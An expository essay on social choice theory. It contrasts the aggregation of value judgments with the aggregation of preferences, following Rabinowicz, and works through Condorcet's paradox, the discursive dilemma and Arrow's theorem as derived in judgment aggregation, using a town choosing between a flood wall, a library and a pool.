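# Combining individual value rankings into a collective value ranking: judgments, preferences and whose values the result reflects

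## Value rankings, preference rankings and the problem of combining them

Groups often need to combine their members' rankings of the same options into one. Prize juries and hiring panels do this, as do electorates that vote by listing candidates in order. Social choice theory, which studies procedures for combining rankings, goes back to French work on voting in the 1780s and took its modern form in the 1950s, mostly as a theory of how to combine preferences. But people also rank things by how good they think they are, and a group that collects such rankings wants a shared judgment of the options' value. In *Democracy*, a short essay he presents as the skeleton of an argument, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz (2011) thought that the same procedure cannot serve both tasks, because one that looks fine for value judgments may be the wrong one for preferences. Rabinowicz (2016) defended the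 same thesis in a longer chapter, *Aggregation of value judgments differs from aggregation of preferences*.

Suppose a town is considering three projects: a flood wall, a library and a swimming pool. The council asks each member of a committee to rank them by how good they would be for the town. It also holds a vote in which every resident ranks them by preference. Anna, a committee member, and Bert, a resident, both put the wall first, the pool second and the library last. Anna has made a claim about what would be good for the town, and she may be wrong, if such claims can be right or wrong at all. A colleague who ranks the library above the pool disagrees with her. Bert has only reported what he wants, so his neighbour can want the library more than the pool without either of them being mistaken.

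The three projects are the alternatives; call the wall a, the library b and the pool c. A ranking orders them from top to bottom and may contain ties. In a value ranking, such as Anna's, the order expresses how good the alternatives are compared with one another. In a preference ranking, such as Bert's, it expresses what a person wants more, whatever she thinks is better. The two have the same form, and one can write either as a set of ordered pairs: the pair (a, b) belongs to the set if and only if the ranking places a at least as high as b. Anna's ranking becomes {(a, c), (a, b), (c, b)}. If she thought the library and the pool equally good, she would have to add (b, c), and a ranking that ties all three alternatives contains all six pairs. (Strictly speaking each alternative also forms a pair with itself, but every ranking contains those pairs, so they make no difference.)

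A set of pairs is a ranking only if it is complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two alternatives, it contains at least one of the two possible pairs. It is transitive if it contains (a, c) whenever it contains (a, b) and (b, c). Three alternatives give three comparisons, each with three possible answers (the first is higher, the second is higher, or they tie). Of the 27 possible combinations, only 13 are rankings.

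### Wanting something and judging it better

Rabinowicz assumes that preferring one alternative to another differs from judging it better. People often prefer something because they judge it better, but not always. Bert may want the pool more than the library without having a clear view of which would be better for the town to have. Or he may think the library better and still want the pool more, perhaps because the pool is better for him, or perhaps because he is irrational. If either case is possible, combining preferences does not reduce to combining judgments. Some theorists recast preferences as judgments of a special kind, but that takes further argument.

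Rabinowicz connects the distinction with two models of democratic voting. In popular democracy, his term for voting in general elections and referenda, the procedure combines voters' preferences into something like a collective preference. In committee democracy, a smaller body of experts or specially appointed laypeople votes, and the procedure combines their opinions into a committee opinion. The committee's question may be evaluative, like the one about the three projects, or factual, such as whether a planned bridge will withstand heavy traffic.

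He admits that this is extremely simplified. A committee member may vote for what suits her personally, and a voter in a referendum may regard his vote as an opinion on the issue that society faces. Representative government adds several more tiers of voting. Looking only at how votes combine also leaves out deliberation, bargaining and who decides what the vote is about. So although the models separate kinds of input, the name of an institution is only a rough guide to which kind it collects. A ballot paper that ranks three projects doesn't show what the voter meant by the order. Whoever designs the count has to settle this beforehand, either by wording the question to make it clear or by assuming how people will interpret it, and some voters will still interpret it differently.

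The economist Amartya Sen had made a similar distinction in 1977, between combining people's interests and combining their judgments. According to *Individual judgments and social choice in Sen’s idea of justice and democracy* (Gilardone and Baujard, 2013), Sen saw problems with using one general framework for all social choice exercises. He insisted that the economist Kenneth Arrow's framework, which takes only rankings as its input, was inadequate for combining interests. In the flood wall example, suppose two residents slightly prefer the pool, while a third will lose her house in the next flood without the wall. Their rankings show that two people prefer the pool and one prefers the wall, but not how much each stands to lose.

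In his 1998 Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen traced this lack of information to the 1930s, when economists came to believe that comparing one person's gains with another's had no scientific basis. They then tried to do welfare economics from each person's ranking alone, which gave them much the same information as ballots provide. Leaving out comparisons of gains and losses seems less serious if the three residents are judging what is best for the town. Each should then take the threatened house into account before ranking anything, and the third resident's judgment is not more likely to be right just because the house is hers.

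Sen's distinction does not exactly match Rabinowicz's, since people's preferences can extend beyond their own interests. For example, a resident may want the library for the sake of other people's children. Arrow's account, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), allows for this because a person's preferences depend both on "tastes" in personal consumption and on socially directed "values", and a single ranking represents the result. There is no mathematical reason to separate tastes from values. As Gilardone and Baujard note, a preference in formal social choice theory is merely an ordering, which may represent someone's actual choices, the satisfaction of her desires, her utility or something else.

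### Two paradoxes of majority voting

Suppose the town's committee has three members, who submit the rankings in the second column below. The remaining columns break each ranking into three comparisons.

| Member | Ranking | a above b? | b above c? | a above c? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | b, c, a | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | c, a, b | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | none | Yes | Yes | No |

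Two of the three members put the wall above the library, two put the library above the pool, and two put the pool above the wall. These majority comparisons form a circle, so no ranking contains them all, and the majority has no favourite even though each member has a clear one. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and political thinker, published this paradox in 1785. The table would be the same if the three members were residents saying what they want.

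A second paradox, which Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described in 1986, comes from the law. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, a court of three judges must decide whether a defendant had a contractual obligation not to do a certain thing (p), whether he did it (q), and whether he is liable for breach of contract (r). Legal doctrine makes him liable if and only if both p and q are true.

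| Judge | Obligation (p) | Action (q) | Liability (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's judgments are consistent with the doctrine, but the majority judgments together violate it. The court can vote on the two issues and infer that the defendant is liable, or it can vote on liability directly and find him not liable. The philosopher Philip Pettit pointed out that this problem can arise without a legal rule, and called the general problem the discursive dilemma. For example, an expert panel can face it when only logic connects its judgments. A majority may hold that carbon dioxide will pass a certain level by 2050, and another majority may hold that if it does, temperatures will rise by more than 3.5 degrees by 2100, while most of the panel denies that temperatures will rise that much.

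The answers in the two tables match cell by cell, and Rabinowicz explains both in the same way. Members 1 and 3 form the majority for a over b, and members 1 and 2 form the majority for b over c. Only member 1 belongs to both majorities, and only member 1 ranks a above c. Two majorities can have only a minority in common, and a conclusion that follows from their combined views may then be supported only by that minority. The two cases differ slightly, because in the court r is equivalent to p and q together, whereas a person can rank a above c without accepting both of the other comparisons, as Anna does when she places the pool between the wall and the library.

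With a fourth alternative, d, the overlap can disappear. Suppose the three members' rankings are b, c, d, a; c, d, a, b; and d, a, b, c. Majorities rank a above b, b above c, and c above d. Together, these majorities imply that a belongs above d, but all three members rank d above a.

Dietrich and List, and also Nehring and Puppe, showed in 2007 that voting on propositions one at a time can go wrong in this way if and only if the propositions and their negations include an inconsistent set of at least three that becomes consistent whichever member is removed. "The wall is better than the library", "the library is better than the pool" and "the pool is better than the wall" form such a set, because any two of them can be true together but all three cannot.

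### Conditions on a procedure, and Arrow's theorem

If majority voting can fail, looking for a better procedure requires saying what would count as better. Theorists of judgment aggregation, the branch of social choice theory that grew out of the court example, begin with an agenda, which is the set of propositions and their negations that the group must accept or reject. A judgment set consists of the propositions on the agenda that one person, or the group, accepts. For example, Judge 2's judgment set contains q, the negation of p and the negation of r. A procedure takes one judgment set from each person and returns one for the group. Arrow's procedures do the same with rankings, and most of the conditions that theorists impose on procedures have one version for judgments and a matching version for rankings.

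| Condition | For judgment sets | For rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on individual judgments on that proposition | The group's ranking of a and b depends only on how individuals rank a against b |
| Unanimity | If everyone accepts a proposition, so does the group | If everyone ranks a above b, so does the group |
| Anonymity | The result stays the same if people exchange judgment sets | The result stays the same if people exchange rankings |
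| Non-dictatorship | Nobody settles the group's judgments regardless of what the others think | There is nobody whose placing of one alternative above another always prevails, whatever the others submit |

The unanimity condition for rankings is often called Weak Pareto. It applies only when everyone strictly ranks a above b; the stronger Pareto condition also covers cases in which some people rank the two equally. Anonymity is a stronger condition than non-dictatorship. A committee of five that gives its chair two votes violates anonymity, but the chair is not a dictator because the other four can outvote the chair.

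Independence is the hardest of the four conditions to grasp, and is easiest to understand through a procedure that lacks it. Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda proposed a points system in which, with four alternatives, each voter gives four points to the first, three to the second, two to the third and one to the last. Suppose one voter ranks them a, b, c, d and two voters rank them b, a, c, d. Then b wins with 11 points to a's 10. If the first voter changes his ranking to a, c, d, b, the score of b falls to 9 and a wins. The group has reversed its order of a and b, although all three voters still rank those two against each other as before. The first voter, whose favourite is a, therefore has a motive to misreport his view of b. When critics raised this, Borda is said to have replied that he had meant his scheme for honest people.

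Arrow asked in 1951 whether any procedure meets a short list of such conditions when a finite group of two or more people ranks three or more alternatives. The procedure must accept every possible combination of individual rankings, of which there are 2,197 even for three people and three alternatives. It must always return a ranking, never a circle. It must also satisfy the unanimity condition, independence and non-dictatorship. Arrow proved that no procedure does all of this. Pairwise majority voting fails only because it does not always return a ranking, and with just two alternatives it meets every condition. Borda's count violates independence. Arrow's proof does not assume anonymity, only the much weaker condition that there is no dictator.

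Judgment aggregation has its own impossibility theorems. List and Pettit proved the first in 2002, for agendas that contain two independent propositions and their conjunction. They showed that no procedure can accept every combination of consistent and complete individual judgment sets, always return a consistent and complete collective set, respect anonymity, and satisfy a strengthened form of independence that also requires treating all propositions alike.

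Arrow's proof does not depend on his rankings being rankings of preference, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists conflicting value rankings among the inputs to which the theorem applies. The reasons for imposing the theorem's conditions do not carry over as easily. Arrow thought the unanimity condition beyond debate, except perhaps on "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". That is a good reason to respect the unanimous preferences of Bert and his neighbours, but it has no bearing on Anna's committee, whose members were not asked what they want. The condition would need a different justification there, for instance that a committee misstates its own opinion if it ranks the library above the wall when every member thinks the wall is better.

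Something similar holds for the requirement that a procedure accept every combination of rankings. Arrow granted that this requirement can be too strong. If the alternatives are ways of dividing a pie, and everyone cares only about the size of his own slice, no one will prefer a smaller slice for himself, so a procedure for combining preferences need not handle rankings in which someone does. But the same people might still judge an equal division best, so a procedure for combining their value rankings would have to handle combinations that their preferences could never produce.

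## When a ranking counts as a set of judgments

Anna's value ranking and Bert's preference ranking consist of the same ordered pairs, so we can't tell from the pairs which one is a set of judgments. The order of people in a queue is also complete and transitive, but nobody asserts anything by standing in a queue. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) treat a judgment as the acceptance or rejection of a proposition, which, unlike confidence, does not come in degrees. A procedure combines judgments in this sense only if everyone is answering the same question and one person's answer can contradict another's. A person must also be able to withhold an answer, even if a particular ballot doesn't allow for it.

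### Value rankings and preference rankings

Anna and her colleagues answer the same question only if they mean the same thing by "better". If she ranks the projects by how good they would be for the town over fifty years, and a colleague ranks them by their effect on next year's budget, the two rankings may differ without any disagreement. Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value Relations*, follows the philosophers Ruth Chang and Joshua Gert in thinking that comparisons of value always depend on a consideration of this kind. We can compare Mozart with Michelangelo as artists or as conversationalists, and the answers may differ. So the council has to name the consideration, or the committee members may answer different questions.

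Once the council has done this, Anna's claim that the pool is better than the library contradicts her colleague's claim that the library is better. The word "better" alone does not guarantee a contradiction. Rast (2024), in *Better-Making Properties and the Objectivity of Value Disagreement*, gives the example of Alice, who says that chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla because she prefers the taste. He argues that this is not really a value comparison, and that someone who prefers vanilla does not directly disagree with what she said. A committee member who ranks the pool first just because she prefers it is likewise reporting a preference, although the form is meant for judgments.

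Bert and his neighbour are in Alice's position, since their rankings can differ without either of them being mistaken. Rabinowicz argues in his 2011 essay that preferences, like judgments, have logical relations to one another, so a lack of such relations can't explain this. If preferring a to b consists in favouring a to a higher degree, then anyone who prefers a to b and b to c must, as a matter of logic, also prefer a to c. Bert's preferences can therefore be incompatible with one another, though they can't contradict his neighbour's.

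Now suppose that Anna knows too little about the running costs of the pool to compare it with the library. She can decline to judge, which differs both from judging the two equally good and from denying that the pool is at least as good as the library. Mongin (2012), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, distinguishes in this way between "not judging that" and "judging that not". List and Pettit draw the same distinction, but then assume that everyone accepts either the proposition or its negation for each proposition on the agenda, so Anna can't decline to judge. Mongin objects that this assumption erases the distinction, and Rabinowicz calls the assumption quite problematic. Rankings have the same problem because they are complete by definition. If Anna has to submit one, she must either guess or declare a tie that she doesn't believe in.

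She may also have a definite view that no ranking can express. Chang argues that two things can be "on a par", or comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. Suppose Anna thinks that neither the library nor the pool is better, and that one extra evening of opening hours wouldn't make the library better than the pool. Then she can't think the two are equally good, because if they were, the extra evening would make the library better. But she isn't withholding judgment either, since she has considered the matter and reached a verdict. A complete ranking can therefore record only some of people's judgments about what is better than what.

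It is harder to say whether Bert can withhold a preference. He can obviously refuse to declare one. Rabinowicz thinks it may also be possible to lack any preference between two things without being indifferent between them, but he finds this much more problematic than abstaining from judgment. The contrast seems weaker than he suggests, because Bert may know so little about the pool that he neither prefers one of the pool and the library to the other nor is indifferent between them. In *Value Relations*, Rabinowicz allows that people who are unfamiliar with the alternatives may be rationally required to have no preference between them. The clearest reason not to count Bert's ranking as a set of judgments is that nobody else's ranking can contradict it.

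### Rankings of what is good for oneself

The council might instead ask each resident to rank the projects by how good they would be for them. Bert can get this wrong, since he may put the pool first without knowing that his house lies in the path of the next flood. An engineer who tells him that the wall would be better for him contradicts him. Bert can also say that he doesn't know. His ranking therefore consists of judgments. But when his neighbour says that the library would be better for her than the pool, she is judging a different proposition, so both of them can be right.

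In a note to the 2011 essay, Rabinowicz calls this a "welfarist" interpretation of popular voting, then mostly leaves it aside. Each voter answers a question about her own good, but the outcome is a judgment about what is good for the collective, which no voter has judged.

This matters because true answers can then produce a false result. In the earlier example, two residents would gain slightly from the pool and the third will lose her house without the wall. Even if all three rank the projects correctly for themselves, a majority count will place the pool above the wall, though the pool is hardly better for the three together. If they had all judged what is best for the group, the majority could have been wrong only if at least two of them were mistaken.

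To draw a conclusion about the group from the three answers, the council needs a principle for weighing one person's gains against another's losses, which the answers do not contain. The conclusion also depends on whom the council includes in the group. The council could give the residents a common agenda by asking all of them what would be better for Bert, what would be better for his neighbour, and so on. Their answers could then contradict one another. But most residents know little about most of the others, and the council would still need the principle.

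### Translating preferences into judgments

When a person ranks a at least as high as b, List and Pettit take this to mean that, from that person's perspective, a is at least as good as b. They interpret the group's preference ranking in the same way, from the group's perspective. They call the resulting claims ranking judgments and use them to compare Arrow's theorem with their own.

Rabinowicz objects to the translation for preference rankings, but not for value rankings. If "from i's perspective" means "according to i", the translation attributes to Bert the opinion that the pool is at least as good as the library. This attribution is false if Bert thinks the library would be better but wants the pool anyway. The phrase could instead mean only that the pool satisfies Bert's wants at least as well as the library does. The translation would then be true of Bert, but his neighbour's ranking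 would concern her wants, so he and she would no longer be answering the same question.

A defender of the translation can reply that the translation is only formal. The comparison with Arrow's theorem requires each person to accept a complete and consistent set of sentences in which "at least as good as" behaves transitively. The meaning of the phrase doesn't matter, and "no further back in the queue than" would work equally well. This reply seems correct, so Rabinowicz's objection does not affect the mathematics. But the reply does not help anyone who wants to draw practical conclusions from the mathematics, because Arrow's reason for the unanimity condition applies only to preferences.

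List and Pettit also found no obvious way to translate in the other direction. Even if we treat every possible judgment set as an alternative and assume that each person ranks her own set first, we can't tell from Judge 2's judgments in the breach-of-contract case how he would rank the other opinions the court could adopt. A theorist could assume that he prefers opinions closer to his own, but the judge never expressed that preference.

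Mongin classes preference as one kind of judgment, which goes further than a formal translation. He writes that if Bob prefers a long monthly meeting to short weekly ones, one can say instead that Bob judges the long meeting preferable. Bob may also judge it more tiring, or more successful. Mongin complains that social choice theory has considered only judgments of preference and neglected all others, including the factual judgments on which preferences rest. He finds a precedent in Condorcet, who held that a voter who prefers A to B accepts the proposition "A is preferable to B".

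The paraphrase is ambiguous because "preferable" can mean either "worthy of preference" or "what I prefer". Franz Brentano, a nineteenth-century philosopher whom Rabinowicz quotes, explained "better" as "worthy of preference". In that sense, judging the pool preferable is the same as judging it better, which Bert might not do. In the second sense, Bob's judgment is only about his own preference, and colleagues who want weekly meetings have no reason to deny it. The paraphrase is harmless when people want what they judge to be better. It suits Condorcet's voters, whom he regarded as fairly competent judges of a true ranking, but it may not suit all voters.

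### Whether preferring involves judging better

Mongin's paraphrase would suit everyone if strictly preferring one thing to another always involved judging it better. Rabinowicz has a theoretical reason to deny that it does. In *Value Relations* he defines *a* as better than *b* if and only if rationality requires preferring *a* to *b*. This definition would be circular if preferring *a* to *b* were itself a judgment that *a* is better. He therefore takes a preference to be a disposition to choose, and adds that one could also take it to be an emotional attitude, such as finding *a* more appealing. This reason applies only to those who accept his definition, which Chang, for one, does not.

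Rabinowicz's account of parity requires the same separation of preference from judgment. On this account, if two alternatives are on a par, it is rationally permissible to prefer either. Suppose Anna knows that the library and the pool are on a par. She may then prefer the pool. But if preferring the pool involved judging it better, she could rationally make a judgment that she knows to be false. So either this account of parity is wrong, or a strict preference need not contain a judgment of overall betterness. Rabinowicz and the philosopher Mauro Rossi debated in 2017 whether strict preferences contain such judgments.

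Everyday conflicts between what people want and what they value provide evidence that doesn't depend on a theory of parity. In *Consistency between tastes and values*, Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy (2000) imagine a member of parliament who campaigns for laws against illegal immigration while employing an illegal immigrant as a babysitter. She costs less than a legal one and doesn't complain when he comes home late. He prefers liberal immigration laws according to his tastes but strict ones according to his values.

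Gravel and colleagues regard the politician as inconsistent, but they need an elaborate test to show it. They suppose that everyone shares the politician's tastes, combine those tastes by a method he accepts, and check whether the result is acceptable by his values. He fails the test, and could pass it by changing either his tastes or his values. If his tastes were already judgments about which laws are better overall, he would simply be contradicting himself, and the test would be unnecessary.

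Someone who thinks that preferring involves judging could answer that the politician does judge liberal laws to be better in one respect, because they are better for him. That may well be true, but it does not make his preferences suitable for judgment aggregation, since other people's preferences would then contain judgments about what is better for them. Showing that every strict preference contains some judgment of betterness is therefore not enough. One would have to show that all the preferences contain judgments about the same kind of betterness, and the politician is a counterexample.

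### Votes as statements about the common interest

The political philosopher David Estlund argued that votes must be statements about the common interest, and that democratic theory should not interpret them as preferences. He made this argument in his dissertation, *The Theoretical Interpretation of Voting* (1986), and in the article *Democracy without Preference* (1990). If he is right, Bert's ballot contains judgments after all, and what Rabinowicz calls popular democracy is committee democracy with a very large committee.

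Estlund's claim concerns only what voting is. Thomas Christiano, in *Voting and Democracy*, separates that question from the questions of what people aim at when they vote and what they ought to aim at. Estlund leaves open whether anyone ought to vote with the common interest in mind, or ought to vote at all. But he thinks that nobody can praise or criticise democracy without first interpreting the act of voting, and that no understanding of "preference" provides an acceptable interpretation. The dissertation examines six such understandings and rejects them all.

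Part of Estlund's case rests on a puzzle from the philosopher Richard Wollheim. Suppose a resident who believes in majority rule votes for the library, and the majority chooses the wall. She now seems to think both that the town should build the library and that it should build the wall instead. If her vote only expressed a want, the result gives her no reason to think she was mistaken, but if it was a statement about the common interest, she may have been wrong and can correct it. Estlund calls this the Correction Solution. He recognises that it could make minorities appear simply to defer to majorities, and argues that only his interpretation of votes can avoid this danger.

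Even if this is the best interpretation for a theory of democracy, it does not change what Bert had in mind when he filled in his ballot. If he ranked the projects by what he wanted, and the council counts his ranking as a judgment about the town's interest, the council will be using evidence about his preferences to draw conclusions about the town's interest.

Horn (2025) takes the opposite side in *Before and After Epistemic Democracy*. He lists Estlund's article among works that value elections as a way of finding correct policies, and argues that such theories misunderstand what voters are doing. In his view, votes express what people want, and democracy is valuable because it lets governments try to satisfy those wants. He draws on the philosopher Everett Hall's postulate that anything a person freely chooses is good, and as good as anything else that someone freely chooses. If so, there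 is no further fact about the common interest for voters to get right or wrong.

The answer may depend on the issue. Horn discusses Ronald Dworkin's distinction between questions whose right answer depends on what people in the community want and questions whose right answer does not. Whether to build a sports centre or a road depends on what people want, but whether to execute murderers does not. The choice between a library and a swimming pool seems to be of the first kind. If so, a committee that wants to judge what is best for the town must first find out what the residents want. The council would then have a reason to collect both kinds of ranking, though not to count them together.

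### Whether judgments need to be true or false

Expressivists hold that value judgments express attitudes rather than describe facts. On this view, Anna isn't reporting a fact about the two projects when she calls the pool better than the library. That seems to put her in the same position as Bert, since wanting something is also an attitude.

But the attitudes can still differ. Rabinowicz points out that one can define betterness in terms of rational preference and still be a non-cognitivist, someone who denies that value judgments are beliefs about facts. Calling a preference rational would then express approval of it. On this reading, Anna's judgment expresses an attitude towards preferences, namely that one must prefer the pool to the library. Bert has that preference, but he may have no attitude towards it, or may even disapprove of it.

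The definition also lets expressivists distinguish rejecting a judgment from not making it. Anna may insist on preferring the pool, or she may tolerate not preferring it, which amounts to denying that the pool is better. She may also take no stand. If she insists on preferring the pool and her colleague insists on preferring the library, nobody can comply with both. They disagree, although neither has made a mistake about the facts.

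Combining judgments requires little more than this. List and Pettit require each person's judgment set to be complete and consistent, and to include any proposition on the agenda that follows from the others in it. They do not require any of the judgments to be true, so even someone who thinks that all value judgments are false could combine them consistently. An expressivist can adopt these requirements if she can explain why some attitudes are inconsistent with others. Philosophers have long disputed whether expressivists can do this for every complex sentence that contains a value word, but comparisons between pairs of alternatives are among the easier cases.

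Finding the true ranking is a more demanding aim. According to Rabinowicz, it presupposes that value judgments can be independently true or false, or at least correct or incorrect, and that people can be competent at making them. Condorcet thought both could well be the case and based his jury theorem on this. Rast defends a modest realism that would provide some of the required correctness. He holds that objective properties make value comparisons true, as when one knife is better than another because it is sharper. If the sharper knife has a worse handle, he treats sharpness and handle quality as separate values that someone has to combine, and sometimes there may be no way to combine them. A committee comparing a library with a swimming pool faces the same difficulty. Its members could be right about every advantage of each and still have no correct overall ranking to find.

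Correctness may also depend on the rankings being combined. *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (Adler 2016) considers theories on which moral facts consist in the idealised preferences of a community of advisers. If these advisers rank the three projects differently, there is no fact about which project is best until the theory specifies how to combine their rankings. The combined ranking cannot be mistaken about a moral fact that it helps constitute. Anna's committee could still try to work out what the ideal advisers would conclude, and its members could be better or worse at this. But if there is nothing for them to be right or wrong about, the council cannot defend its procedure by saying that it tends to find the true ranking, or give Anna's ranking more weight because she is more often right.

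## Reading a ranking pair by pair

On the piecemeal reading, Anna's value ranking of three projects answers six questions: whether the wall is at least as good as the library, whether the library is at least as good as the wall, and the same two questions for each of the other pairs. The agenda consists of the six corresponding propositions and their negations. Anna ranks the wall (a) first, the pool (c) second and the library (b) third. Suppose her colleague Carl also puts the wall first but thinks the library and the pool are equally good. They then disagree on only one proposition, that the library is at least as good as the pool.

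| Proposition | Anna | Carl |
|---|---|---|
| a is at least as good as b | Yes | Yes |
| b is at least as good as a | No | No |
| a is at least as good as c | Yes | Yes |
| c is at least as good as a | No | No |
| b is at least as good as c | No | Yes |
| c is at least as good as b | Yes | Yes |

Anna's judgment set contains the three propositions she accepts and the negations of the three she rejects. Six yes-or-no questions allow 64 patterns of answers. Completeness excludes every pattern with two noes for the same pair. Transitivity excludes others, such as those with a yes to "a is at least as good as b" and "b is at least as good as c" but a no to "a is at least as good as c". Only the 13 patterns that correspond to rankings remain.

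### Contradictions between comparisons

Ordinary logic allows all 64 patterns because it treats the six propositions as unrelated sentences. Theorists therefore have to add completeness and transitivity as premises. List and Pettit write them as general propositions that everyone accepts. Dietrich and List (2006), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, build them into the definition of what follows from what. Either way, a person whose comparisons are not transitive contradicts herself, much like a judge who accepts the obligation and the action but denies liability.

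Condorcet's paradox then becomes a contradiction between majority judgments. The table shows his three rankings again, with all six propositions and transitivity on the agenda.

| Proposition | Member 1 (a, b, c) | Member 2 (b, c, a) | Member 3 (c, a, b) | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a is at least as good as b | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| b is at least as good as a | No | Yes | No | No |
| b is at least as good as c | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
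| c is at least as good as b | No | No | Yes | No |
| a is at least as good as c | Yes | No | No | No |
| c is at least as good as a | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transitivity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The majority accepts one direction for every pair, so its judgments satisfy completeness. But the majority judges that a is at least as good as b, that b is at least as good as c, and that a is not at least as good as c, while everyone accepts transitivity. Those four judgments can't all be true. Transitivity plays the same role here as the legal doctrine does in the court example.

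Grossi, in *From Preferences to Judgments and Back*, derives the same contradiction without adding transitivity as a premise. He treats the alternatives as sentences with degrees of truth, where higher-ranked alternatives are truer. "If b, then a" holds whenever b is ranked no higher than a, and transitivity follows from the way "if" works in this logic. This is purely a formal device, because alternatives such as a flood wall are not actually true or false.

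### Deriving Arrow's theorem

If rankings contain no ties, denying that a is better than b means that b is better than a. With three alternatives there are then only three questions, one for each pair. The only patterns of answers that are not rankings are the two circles, in which a is better than b, b than c, and c than a, or the reverse.

List and Pettit use this simpler agenda to prove an impossibility theorem for rankings. No procedure can allow every possible combination of strict rankings as input, always return a strict ranking, respect anonymity, and decide every comparison by the same standard, based only on who accepts it. Condorcet's rankings prove this for three members. "a is better than b", "b is better than c" and "c is better than a" each have two supporters, so the procedure must accept all three or reject all three, and either way the result is a circle. The theorem does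 not need the unanimity condition, but its other conditions are stronger than Arrow's.

Dietrich and List derive Arrow's theorem, for strict rankings, by examining how closely the propositions on an agenda are connected. They call an agenda *minimally connected* if it meets two requirements. First, it must contain an inconsistent set of three or more propositions, all needed for the inconsistency, which is the kind of set that makes majority voting fail. Second, it must contain an inconsistent set, also with every member needed for the inconsistency, that becomes consistent if we negate some even number of its members. A circle of three comparisons meets both requirements, since reversing its first two comparisons leaves the ranking c, b, a.

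The requirement about even numbers excludes a strange procedure, in which a committee accepts exactly those propositions that an odd number of its members accept. On some agendas, a committee of three could follow this procedure and never contradict itself, but with rankings it could. If the members submit a, b, c; a, c, b; and c, a, b, then all three rank a above b, one ranks b above c, and one ranks c above a. The committee would have to accept all three of these judgments, which are inconsistent.

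An agenda is *path-connected* if a chain of inferences leads from any proposition on it to any other. (This leaves aside propositions that are true or false by logic alone.) Each inference may use other propositions on the agenda as assumptions, provided that they are compatible with its starting point and don't by themselves imply its conclusion. For example, a chain leads from "a is better than b" to its opposite:

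- If b is better than c, then "a is better than b" implies "a is better than c".
- If b is better than a, then "a is better than c" implies "b is better than c".
- If c is better than a, then "b is better than c" implies "b is better than a".

The chain doesn't prove a contradiction, because each step makes a different assumption.

Dietrich and List's Theorem 2 concerns agendas that are connected in both ways, which they call strongly connected. On such an agenda, a procedure must be a dictatorship if it accepts every combination of complete and consistent judgment sets, always returns a complete and consistent set, and satisfies independence and the unanimity condition. They show that the agenda of strict comparisons is strongly connected whenever there are at least three alternatives. Arrow's theorem for strict rankings follows, because each part of it has an exact counterpart in Theorem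 2.

| Arrow's theorem for strict rankings | Theorem 2 |
|---|---|
| At least three alternatives | A strongly connected agenda |
| A strict ranking | A complete and consistent judgment set |
| Every combination of rankings is allowed | Every combination of such judgment sets is allowed |
| The result is always a ranking | The result is always complete and consistent |
| Independence, applied to pairs of alternatives | Independence, applied to propositions |
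| Unanimity, applied to strict rankings | Unanimity, applied to propositions |
| Dictator | Dictator |

For rankings, the reasoning behind the theorem is fairly short. Call a set of people decisive for a comparison if the group accepts the comparison whenever they accept it and everyone else rejects it. Suppose members 1 and 3 are decisive for a over b, and both submit the ranking a, b, c, while member 2 submits b, c, a. The group must put a above b because members 1 and 3 are decisive, and b above c because everyone does. It must therefore put a above c, which only members 1 and 3 accept. By independence, the group's ranking of a and c depends only on how each member ranks those two, so members 1 and 3 are decisive for a over c as well. Repeating this step along the chains of inference shows that they are decisive for every comparison.

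Suppose that members 1 and 2 are also decisive. With Condorcet's rankings, members 1 and 3 secure a over b, and members 1 and 2 secure b over c. The group must then put a above c, although only member 1 does, so member 1 is decisive alone. In general, the people whom two decisive sets have in common also form a decisive set. The people common to all the decisive sets therefore form one as well, and there must be at least one such person, because the group can't accept what everybody rejects. Whenever the committee splits into two camps over a comparison, one camp must be decisive. This person belongs to every decisive set, so her camp always wins and she is a dictator.

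Dietrich and List mention an agenda that is not path-connected, that of a climate panel like the one described earlier. Such a panel can avoid dictatorship. For example, it could require every member's agreement to accept that emissions will pass the threshold, but only one member's agreement to accept that this would cause warming, or that there will be warming. The panel's judgments would always be consistent, because if everyone accepts the first proposition, anyone who accepts the second must also accept the third. This would be a strange way to run a panel, but it also satisfies independence, unanimity and anonymity.

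Porello (2010), in *Ranking judgments in Arrow's setting*, goes in the opposite direction and proves List and Pettit's theorem about rankings as a corollary of Arrow's. Arrow assumes the unanimity condition, which List and Pettit don't. One way to deal with this difference is to notice that a procedure with one standard for all comparisons must either follow every unanimous comparison or reverse every one. If it reverses them, flipping each collective ranking it produces gives a procedure that satisfies unanimity. Arrow's theorem then implies that the original procedure always returns the reverse of one person's ranking, which violates anonymity.

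Dietrich and List recognise that one can object to treating preferences as beliefs about what is better, as Rabinowicz does. They reply that "a is better than b" could instead mean "a is socially preferred to b", with each person's set containing the propositions she desires rather than those she believes. The derivation still holds, but Bert's set would then contain his desires about what the town prefers, so the procedure would no longer combine judgments in the ordinary sense.

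### Why ties loosen the match

When ties are allowed, we need to know both whether someone thinks a is at least as good as b and whether they think b is at least as good as a. If Carl says yes to the first question, he may think a is better or that the two are equally good, and we need his answer to the second question to know which. Arrow's independence condition lets the group use both answers when it decides whether a is at least as good as b, while the independence condition for judgments lets it use only the answers to that same question.

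The unanimity condition also becomes stronger. If half the committee ranks a above b and the other half ties them, everyone accepts that a is at least as good as b, so the group must accept it too. Arrow's condition does not apply in this case, because half the members do not rank a above b. Dietrich and List acknowledge in a note that their theorem implies only a slightly weaker form of Arrow's theorem when ties are allowed, because it assumes more than Arrow did.

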